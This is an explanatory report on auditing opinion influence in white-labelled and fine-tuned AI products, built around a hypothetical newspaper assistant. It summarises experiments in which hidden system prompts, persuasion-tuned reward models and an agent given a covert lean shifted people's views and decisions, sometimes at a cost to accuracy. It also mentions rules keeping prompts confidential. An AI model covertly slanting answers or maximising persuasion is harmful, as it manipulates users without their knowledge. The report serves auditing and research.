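# Auditing opinion influence in white-labelled and fine-tuned AI products

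## How a downstream product comes to differ from its base model

A white-labelled AI product is a chatbot, search tool or writing aid that one company offers under its own name but runs on another company's model. A bank's help desk and a newspaper's question box may both send what users type to the same large language model, a program trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. The general model underneath such a product is called the base model. The company that trains it is the provider, and the company that builds a product on it is the deployer, though AI laws sometimes define both terms more narrowly.

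Deployers rarely use a base model unchanged. They train it further, write standing instructions for it, choose the documents it draws on and design the page where its answers appear. Any of these choices can alter what a user reads about politics or society. Opinion influence occurs only when the product's answers or suggestions change what users believe or the views they express.

The supply chain that brings a model's output to a reader often includes more than two companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants into suppliers of computing infrastructure, suppliers of data, model providers, intermediaries that sell services such as monitoring, user-facing firms, and users. One company can hold several of these roles. Users can often see little of what happens upstream.

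### One question, five layers

In a hypothetical case, a regional newspaper called the Courier licenses a base model to answer readers' questions in a box on its website labelled "Ask the Courier". The city council will soon vote on a limit to rent increases, and a reader types, "Should the city cap rents?" The reply depends on five layers, which are the places where someone can change the product's behaviour.

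The base model already has tendencies before the Courier modifies it. Its provider trained it on general text and then on examples of good answers, which reflected the provider's decisions about political questions. Those decisions differ between providers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes professional reticence the default. Claude may discuss the arguments on a contested topic such as abortion but should withhold its own opinion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its equivalent document in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new text the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. So two unmodified models could already answer the rent question differently, at least when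 a reader insists on a verdict.

Next, the Courier wants answers in its house style. Its engineers fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand of the paper's own articles. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. The examples include years of leading articles against rent control. The engineers wanted the model to learn short sentences and local spelling, but it may also pick up some of the argument against rent control. The finished product contains no readable text that records whether it did.

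Fine-tuning a base model produces what researchers call a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and is then trained further, merged with other models, or quantized (stored with its weights at lower numerical precision). This definition excludes models that reuse only another model's architecture or code. It also excludes products that give an unchanged model new instructions, although their answers may differ from the original's just as much.

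The third layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user usually cannot see. The provider may supply one, and the Courier adds its own, in which it tells the model to answer as the newspaper's assistant, rely on the paper's reporting and stay under 100 words. Nothing in the Courier's prompt concerns rent, but the word limit may leave room for the case against a cap and only half a sentence of the case for it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) warn of unintended side effects, and they found in experiments that the same detail about a person could bias answers differently depending on whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message.

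A deployer can also write parts of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised in October 2026, notes that developers may send the model any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The Courier could therefore begin every session with an invented exchange in which the assistant has already criticised rent caps, and the model would continue from there.

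Retrieved sources and memory form the fourth layer. Before the model answers, the Courier's software searches the paper's archive and adds the closest matches to the prompt, in this case two leading articles and a report of a landlords' press conference. OpenAI assigns no authority to such material, so the model should ignore any command hidden in an old article. But the model still takes its facts and quotations from the articles, so if they are one-sided, a faithful summary of them will be too.

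A product with memory can answer the same question differently for different users. If a landlord mentioned last month that she lets out two flats, the software may have stored that, and a tenant who asks the same question may get an answer with a different emphasis. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Such context can improve an answer about a lease, but on a question of public policy it can also lead the product to give each user the version that suits them.

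The last difference is the interface. The answer appears under the Courier's masthead, beside a link to that morning's leading article and a button with a suggested follow-up: "How do rent caps hurt small landlords?" The answer may be balanced, but the suggested question assumes that rent caps do hurt small landlords. The base model has no information about any of these surroundings. OpenAI acknowledges that in products built on its API (the connection through which a deployer's software sends text to the model and gets answers back), the model cannot tell how its messages relate to what the end user sees. Hopkins and colleagues say that user-facing firms heavily influence how people interpret and use a model that someone else trained.

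### Whose instructions prevail, and who can read them

Several parties write instructions for the Courier's assistant. These instructions can conflict, so providers rank them. OpenAI's 2025 ranking has five levels of authority, and anything outside those levels has none. The examples in the last column are from the Courier, which is an invented newspaper.

| Level | Who writes it | What overrides it | Example |
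|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing | Refuse to help a reader plan an attack on a councillor |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules | Stricter rules for readers under 18 |
| Developer | The deployer; OpenAI supplies defaults | Root and system rules | Rely on the paper's own reporting |
| User | The end user; OpenAI supplies defaults | All levels above | Give me both sides |
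| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | All levels above, even by implication | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Retrieved documents, tool results, quoted text, the model's earlier replies | Not binding unless a higher level delegates authority | A command hidden in an archived article |

Neumann and colleagues reduce the hierarchy in OpenAI's Model Spec to three parties, with the model's developer ahead of the deployer and the deployer ahead of the user. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 revision left the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic likewise names three parties whose instructions count: itself, "operators" (its word for deployers) and users. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without requiring a justification.

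If the Courier's prompt calls for the paper's own position on a political question and the reader asks for both sides, the Courier's instruction ranks higher unless a root or system rule forbids it. Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI prohibits all deployments from using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes, but a product can go well beyond a newspaper's editorial line before it reaches that limit.

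OpenAI says it gives developers this latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. This argument works for restrictions that users notice, such as refusals, because they can switch to another assistant. But a reader who gets a fluent, slightly slanted paragraph has no reason to switch, so competition offers little protection against subtle slant, the change that matters most here.

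The ranking also describes intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Constantin reports the same admission for the 2026 version. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models struggled to follow complex constraints, particularly in long dialogues. An auditor who has read all the instructions would still have to test how the model responds to them.

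Neumann and colleagues conclude that, depending on the supply chain, no single party may be well placed to understand all the instructions behind an answer. A provider may not know which applications its model serves. Even where the Courier's prompt passes through its servers, the provider may not be able to tell from the prompt who the readers are or what the archive contains. The Courier may not know that the provider has inserted a system message, let alone what it contains. The reader typically sees only her own question and the reply.

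Asking the assistant is a poor way to find out what its prompt contains. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, suggests that deployers use a prompt telling the model to decline to disclose its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A model with these instructions cannot be relied on to describe its prompt accurately, and an outsider has nothing to check its answers against. Publishing prompts would help. Anthropic has shared its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, according to an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. But a provider's published prompt does not show what the Courier wrote in its own.

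### How the model reaches the deployer

How much the provider can see or correct depends on how it supplies the model. If customers use the model through an API, the provider keeps the weights, runs the model and receives each request. It can insert system messages, suspend customers who break its terms, and replace the model with a newer version. A replacement can change the product's answers while its name stays the same, which auditors call drift. The Courier's assistant may drift even if nobody at the newspaper has changed it.

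A downstream product may get its base model through an intermediary. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. In such cases the original provider still decides how to train the model and whether to keep supplying it, but the reseller may hold the customer's contract and the usage logs, and may add its own prompt. A newspaper that buys a finished assistant from a software vendor might not know which base model it uses, or notice when the vendor swaps it for a cheaper one.

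The provider has the least control when a customer downloads the model's weights. If the Courier downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the provider sees no requests and cannot insert a message, push an update or withdraw the copy. It keeps only the licence, if it has the means to enforce one, and the effects of its training on the weights, which the Courier can alter by fine-tuning. In a hierarchy like OpenAI's, the provider no longer occupies the top ranks, and whoever runs the software writes the system message.

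Many derived models are built on just a few base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the base of 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. The share built on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. A lean in Qwen's weights could therefore appear in many products if fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

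These shares cover only public uploads. Lambert and Brand traced each derived model through a tag identifying its parent, and left out any with five or fewer downloads. A firm that downloads a model once, fine-tunes it privately and serves a million readers adds one download to the statistics and no derived model. Shares of actual use also differ from shares of derived models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%.

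The public record is thinner for models behind an API. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, ran monthly web searches back to November 2022, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations and other actors, 4,520 of which appeared at least three times. These include investors, chip makers and public bodies, so the total is not a count of products. Coverage is densest around the large providers, and the data omit private deals, which probably include many white-label contracts because the supplier's name tends to be hidden in them.

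### What an audit measures

An audit measures a product's behaviour against a stated standard and reports the result to someone who can act on it. A reader's screenshot of a slanted answer becomes part of an audit when someone has defined in advance what counts as a slant, has asked enough questions to rule out a fluke, and sends the result to the Courier's editor, the provider or a regulator. The recipient matters because each can fix different things. The editor can rewrite the newspaper's prompt but cannot retrain the base model. The provider can, but it does not choose the articles in the archive.

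Most outsiders can run only a black-box audit, which uses a product's inputs and outputs without access to weights, training data or system prompts. In such an audit, they may have to answer three questions about the Courier's assistant, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

To find out whether the product leans, the auditor asks the assistant a set of questions about rent policy, repeats each one because a model's answers vary from run to run, and has people or another model score how far the answers favour one side. The auditor does not need to know how the product works.

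To tell whether a downstream change caused the lean, the auditor needs a baseline for comparison, such as the unmodified base model's answers to the same questions. If those answers are just as hostile to rent caps, the Courier inherited the lean. If they are not, something between the provider and the reader made the difference, and the auditor has to find which layer, and so which company, was responsible. This work is called attribution. Hopkins and colleagues explain that the output alone seldom settles the matter because AI systems can be non-injective, meaning that two or more different inputs can lead to the same output. The fine-tuning, the word limit and the landlords' press conference could each have produced the same paragraph about rents. The Courier's engineers can switch the layers off one at a time and watch what changes, but an outsider usually cannot, and may not even know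 which base model to use as the baseline.

Auditors need to measure users' views to find out whether an assistant changed them, because no number of scored answers can show this. The cleanest design randomly assigns people to the altered assistant or an unaltered one and compares their views afterwards. Even a strongly slanted answer may not influence readers, perhaps because they see the publisher's name and discount the answer. Influence is also not proof of wrongdoing by itself, since an accurate and even-handed answer may change minds simply by including a fact that readers did not know.

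Measuring a lean also requires some idea of what an answer without one would look like, and there is no agreed definition of "neutral". The providers' documents differ, with reticence as Anthropic's default and objectivity as OpenAI's. Neumann and colleagues note that companies further down the chain may work with conflicting definitions of fairness. Auditors therefore use substitutes for neutrality that they can measure.

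One test is whether the assistant treats mirrored requests equally. The auditor asks for a speech in favour of the rent cap and a speech against it, then compares the length and quality of the speeches and the assistant's willingness to help with each. The auditor doesn't need a view on who is right about rents, but someone has to decide which requests mirror each other. The evidence on the two sides is also not always equally strong, and an assistant that refuses both speeches passes the test.

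Another substitute standard is a match with public opinion, as measured by surveys. The auditor must then decide whether the relevant public is the city, the country or the Courier's subscribers, and what counts as a match. If 60% of residents support the cap, the assistant might support it in six answers out of ten, report the split in every answer, or lean mildly in favour throughout. The majority can also be wrong when the question has a factual answer.

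The remaining substitute is to use the base model as the baseline and test for any change from it. This suits the question of what the deployer did, because it isolates the difference between the product and the base model. But it misses any lean the base model already had, and it flags corrections as well as distortions.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an audit finds that a product leans to one side. Suppose the Courier's assistant writes equally good speeches for and against the rent cap and gives both sides equal space in its ordinary answers. It passes the test of mirrored requests. But if 64% of the city favours the cap and the bare base model leaned slightly in favour too, the same answers lean towards the landlords when measured against local opinion or the base model.

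## Experiments with people: do altered models change opinions?

Most of the evidence on whether slanted output changes people's opinions comes from randomised experiments. These assign participants to models at random, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the model.

### A writing assistant with a hidden opinion

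Early experiments on slanted writing aids dealt with restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) turned to public issues in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They studied what they call latent persuasion, in which a model that produces some views more often than others may sway the people who write with it, even if nobody wrote a message to convince them.

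The participants, 1,506 adults in the United States, replied to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. One group's assistant argued that social media is good for society, and the other's argued that it is bad.

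The researchers produced the slant much as a deployer could, with instructions hidden from participants. Their software added a line before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. With this line alone, the model still supported the opposite view when a participant argued firmly for it, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Human raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested with both instructions supported the intended side. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce the intended opinion.

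Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The assistants affected participants' own opinions less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who had written unaided. The size of such an effect can be expressed as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. For the survey answers, *d* was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects by convention. For the opinions expressed in the posts, it was 0.5.

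Haste mattered, but it does not seem to explain the whole effect. Paid participants may have accepted whatever the assistant offered so they could finish quickly, and the posts of those who spent under 160 seconds writing shifted almost twice as far as the posts of those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers' posts shifted too, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

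One weakness of the design is that Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' views beforehand, because they feared that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to it. They instead asked at the end what participants had thought before they started, and the treatment had slightly shifted even those recollections. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups valid, but the data cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

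Few participants noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of participants whose view the assistant supported and 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still called the assistant balanced and reasonable.

### Contested issues, and warnings that did not help

Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as their topic because few people hold entrenched views on it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues then applied the design to topics on which views are more entrenched, including the death penalty, standardised testing in education, and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The team ran two preregistered experiments, with plans filed in advance, on a total of 2,582 participants. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's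 *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, participants' attitudes in a later survey converged towards the AI's position. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the work, also reports that their writing converged and that most of them were unaware of it.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's length. We cannot convert this to a *d* and compare it with the 2023 figure without knowing how widely the answers spread.

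Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* reports that participants who used none of the suggested text also moved towards the AI's position. People who reject every suggestion are not a random sample. In the 2023 experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so we would expect people who accepted none to end up further than average from the AI's view. If they still moved closer to it, reading the suggestions was probably enough to shift their opinions.

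Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested telling people about the bias, the remedy a cautious deployer would think of first. They warned some participants and debriefed others, using messages modelled on those in real AI applications. Unsung reports that neither significantly reduced the shift. The experiment might have missed a small benefit, but a small-print warning under the Courier's answer box is unlikely to undo a slant in the answers.

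### Two levers in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points, and xAI's Grok 3 moved them by 9.1.

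Prompting was one of the two levers in the title. In each conversation, the software randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. One was a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories or recast the issue in moral terms. The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction. The paper's abstract reports this difference of a little over two points as a 27% increase. Moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction.

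The other way the team tried to make models more persuasive was post-training, meaning any training that follows a model's first long pass through general text. Fine-tuning models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no significant gain, but adding a reward model worked. The team trained this second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Across all the tests, the largest gain from post-training was 51%. On commercial models, which their makers had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.6 points.

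A deployer can use both methods. The first needs only a system prompt, and the instruction that worked best, to give readers facts and figures, sounds like good editorial practice. In the experiment, though, the model had also been told to persuade, so the result does not show that factual answers are slanted. It suggests that when a product already favours a side, asking it for more evidence makes it argue that side more effectively. The second method, the reward model, takes more skill, but it works with a model whose weights the deployer cannot change, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it with several such models. An auditor who read the Courier's system prompt and confirmed that the base model was unaltered would not detect this kind of filter.

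Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims with the help of AI and professional fact-checkers, and found that where either method made models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate. The persuasive conversations contained many claims. When prompted to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. A reader of the Courier would have little chance of verifying 25 claims about rents during a conversation.

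The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although they shared a name and differed only in post-training. Post-training changes that a deployer may not control or think about can therefore make its product more persuasive. Personalisation had little effect. Giving the model a participant's initial attitude, and in some versions demographic details, added 0.4 points on average, so a product's memory of its users seems to affect persuasion less than its instructions and training do.

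### An agent with an assigned lean

People also encounter AI opinions while working, including when they use agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions.

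Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, a task with no political content. They then recommended either extending or ending the programme. During the evaluation they made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For example, they had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to assess all members or only the farms that had enrolled. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists all four choices.

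For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt told it the result. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and give way if the evidence clearly supported the other option. Across the four choices of method, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share of participants choosing an option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

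The final recommendation also had its own coin flip, but the effect there was smaller (17 points) and not statistically significant. The four earlier choices, however, largely determined what the data appeared to show. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the agent's leans on those choices were right for 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An assistant helping a council officer evaluate a rent cap could influence the conclusion in the same way, through the choice of which flats to count, without offering any opinion on rents.

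More than half of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. The experiment therefore shows a change in people's decisions and the reasons they gave, but is weaker evidence of a change in belief.

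The 86% figure warrants caution. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, and that participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task was low-stakes and nearly value-neutral, and suspects that people resist more when a hidden bias goes against their convictions or the task matters to them. That seems likely for rent control, since many tenants and landlords have firm views on it before they ask anything.

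The agent was not neutral even without an assigned lean. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned none. If a deployer writes no instructions on such matters, the agent follows the base model's tendencies, and every analyst who uses that model may receive the same advice.

### How the interface selects ideas

The 86%, the 12 points and the *d* of 0.2 measure different outcomes on different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank agents, chat and autocomplete by how strongly they influence users. The interfaces can instead be compared by when they present the model's view and what the user is doing at that moment.

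Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how inline suggestions, which arrive mid-thought, affect writers. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed each of them straight afterwards over a replay of the session showing every pause, suggestion and deletion. They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions.

In the classic account of composition, a writer searches memory for an idea, puts it into words, writes them down and then evaluates the result. Bhat and colleagues found that rapid suggestions change this order. When the writer pauses to think, a finished sentence appears, and she evaluates it instead of searching memory for an idea. If it seems acceptable, she builds on it, often before working out what she would have written herself. She feels in control throughout because she can delete anything.

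Suppose a reader is writing to the Courier's letters page with a tool of this kind. She types "A rent cap would" and the tool suggests "discourage landlords from carrying out repairs". She disagrees and deletes it, then spends her next two sentences arguing that landlords already neglect repairs. Her opinion has not changed, but her letter is now about repairs, and she never makes the point she might have made about her neighbours moving away. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the long-studied power of news media to influence which subjects people think about.

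Their logs fit this account. When suggestions touched on a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers controlled for text that writers had accepted directly. But the logs alone cannot establish that the suggestions caused this. The assistant continues what the writer has typed, so it may suggest a sentence about bullying because she was already planning to write about it. The earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned the slant each writer received, and the groups differed from their first sentence. Gradual persuasion by argument would have produced a growing gap, whereas an assistant that steers the choice of ideas would have an effect at once.

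Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message to read instead of a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Chat does not seem to be weaker than written text, even though it gives users more warning. Someone who asks a question expects an answer and can dispute it. A newspaper's question box could therefore have more influence than a leading article with the same arguments, although no experiment here has tested the two side by side under a familiar newspaper's name.

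In Anthropic's trial, KIberblick reports, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When participants had committed to a position first and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a lower figure for a different task, in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing an AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and almost never where it agreed. Judging faces has little in common with choosing a statistical method, so the difference between 60% and 33% doesn't show whether it matters who speaks first. But a product that asks for the user's view before giving its own would at least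 leave a record of what the user thought beforehand.

### From the laboratory to a product

Most of the slants in these experiments were deliberate and strong. A deployer's slant may be accidental and mild, as when the Courier's model picks up hostility to rent caps from fine-tuning. Jakesch and colleagues found that the model dropped their first hidden instruction when the writer argued firmly for the other side. A mild slant might behave the same way, affecting mainly people who have not made up their minds and fading from the answers that committed readers see.

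The best evidence on unintended slant comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 British writers each responded to three political propositions, writing one paragraph on each without help. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit that version freely. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI.

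In the AI-assisted paragraphs, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. No one had asked for this, and the three models distorted their views in the same directions. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Those who saw a disclaimer about the effect behaved much like the rest. In a further test, instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

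Röttger and colleagues measured how writers' opinions came across to others, so the writers' own beliefs may not have changed. The views they expressed did change, which is also opinion influence, and it can reach people who don't use the product. Among 8,798 further readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more.

The experiments also compare different things and follow people for different lengths of time, which limits what each can show about a real product.

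| Experiment | Source of the slant | Compared with | Exposure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Hidden instructions | Writing unaided; the opposite slant | About 6 minutes | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Orders to persuade, some with added training | No persuasive conversation; other prompts and training | About 9 minutes | One month later, for GPT-4o |
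| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Hidden system prompt | The opposite lean | About an hour | After the task |
| Röttger and colleagues | None added | The same writers' unaided text | Three paragraphs | Readers' ratings of the text |

None of these experiments compares a deployer's altered assistant with the same assistant unaltered, which is what an auditor of the Courier would need. Jakesch and colleagues' unaided writers had no assistant, so the gap between them and the others could be partly due to having an assistant. Comparing the two slanted groups avoids this problem, because both had the same tool. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest when they test one model with and without the reward model, but both versions were instructed to persuade.

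The effects also fade. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the Hackenburg study retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift, so about 4 points of a 10-point shift would remain. But a reader who consults the Courier's assistant every week may meet the same slant again before the last effect has gone. Repetition might add to the effect or teach her to discount the source, and we can't tell which from a six-minute session.

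Paying participants can affect results in more than one way. Paid participants have a reason to hurry, which increased the effect in the 2023 writing study, but they may also be more attentive than someone glancing at an answer. Participants in the Hackenburg study could have collected their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so boredom does not explain that result. Unlike paid participants, users of a product choose whether to ask about rents at all. Those who ask may be undecided, and so easier to persuade, or partisans looking for arguments to support their side.

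Finally, laboratory experiments leave out other influences on opinion. A reader of the Courier also hears from councillors, neighbours and perhaps a rival assistant with the opposite lean. Their arguments may cancel out the product's arguments or reinforce them, as the leading article beside the answer does when it makes the same case.

### Reading a lean score when nobody has measured the users

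Most auditors have only the product's answers, but they can use these experiments to infer the likely direction of its influence. On average, people's writing, attitudes or decisions moved towards the model's side, whether they used autocomplete, chat or an agent. If the Courier's assistant argues against rent caps in nearly every answer, auditors can reasonably expect some undecided readers to move that way and cannot rely on them to notice the slant.

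Estimating a change of opinion from a lean score would require knowing how much influence each degree of slant has. The 2023 experiment tested only one degree, in which suggestions took one side 86% of the time and the share of people who agreed with that side rose by 10 percentage points. A product that favours landlords in 55% of its answers is much less slanted, and a slant half as strong would not necessarily have half the effect. A lean score also weights the auditor's questions equally, whereas real readers may ask two of them constantly and the others never.

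A product that scores near zero may also influence opinions. The assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested made people on both sides of an issue seem more extreme. If an auditor averaged the lean across supporters and opponents of a rent cap, the two exaggerations could cancel out, leading the auditor to report that the product was balanced. A judge looking for political bias would also have found none in the advice to measure yield per hectare, although such advice strongly influenced what the analysts recommended.

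The deployer could directly measure the effect on its users' opinions. The Courier could give half its readers the current assistant and the other half a version without the newspaper's fine-tuning and instructions, then survey both groups, with their consent, a month later. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two averages. If the slant were mild and its effect faded to 0.05 over the month, the test would need about 6,300 in each. A large newspaper might manage that, but an outside auditor would have to pay participants and would need the Courier's help to obtain the unmodified version.

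## Experiments on models: what prompts and fine-tuning change

The experiments with people measured how an already slanted model affected its users. Other researchers have studied how a model becomes slanted. They change its instructions or train it a little further, then ask the changed and unchanged versions the same questions and compare the answers. They don't measure anyone's opinions, but because they change one layer at a time, they can trace a shift in the answers to its cause.

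### The same fact in two places

If the Courier's software has stored that a reader is a union member, it can include this in the system prompt, or the reader may mention it in her question. Neumann and colleagues compared these two placements in six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a cheaper one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "union leader", based on the categories of personal data that European law protects most strictly.

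In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for a reader from each group. A second program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative versions across readers, then averaged these gaps. A large average means that a model's description of a group, such as centrists, depends heavily on who the reader is. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the reader's identity was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The difference was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335), smaller for GPT-4o (0.127) and practically zero for GPT-4o mini.

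When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but preserve economic inequality. For a nationalist, it described them as lacking courage. When users stated these identities themselves, the model gave both nearly the same neutral description of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

The second experiment tested decisions by having the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as four patients waiting for an organ transplant. When the identity was stated outright, five of the six models departed further from their usual ranking if it was in the system prompt. When the researchers only hinted at the identity through a person's tastes and habits, the larger models departed less if the hints were in the system prompt.

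However, the two conditions differed in more than position. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt named the identity and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the effect, perhaps most of it, may come from that extra instruction. A cleaner test would have used the same sentence in both positions. The result still matters to deployers, since they might well write a similar instruction when personalising a product. But the companies have since replaced all six models, so the result is a reason to test position in a current product rather than an estimate of what that test would find.

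### How far a persona moves the answers

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how far openly political instructions can move the positions that newer models express (their steerability). They wrote 12 personas, each a system prompt of up to 250 words that told the model what it believed. The personas pointed in four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths, from moderate to radical. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.1, responded to 70 statements from a political quiz on a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each model took the quiz ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

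The researchers found that scores varied far more with the persona than with the model. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the quiz's economic axis and 93% on its axis from tradition to progress, while differences between the models' average positions accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Most of the remaining variation arose because a given persona shifted some models' scores more than others'.

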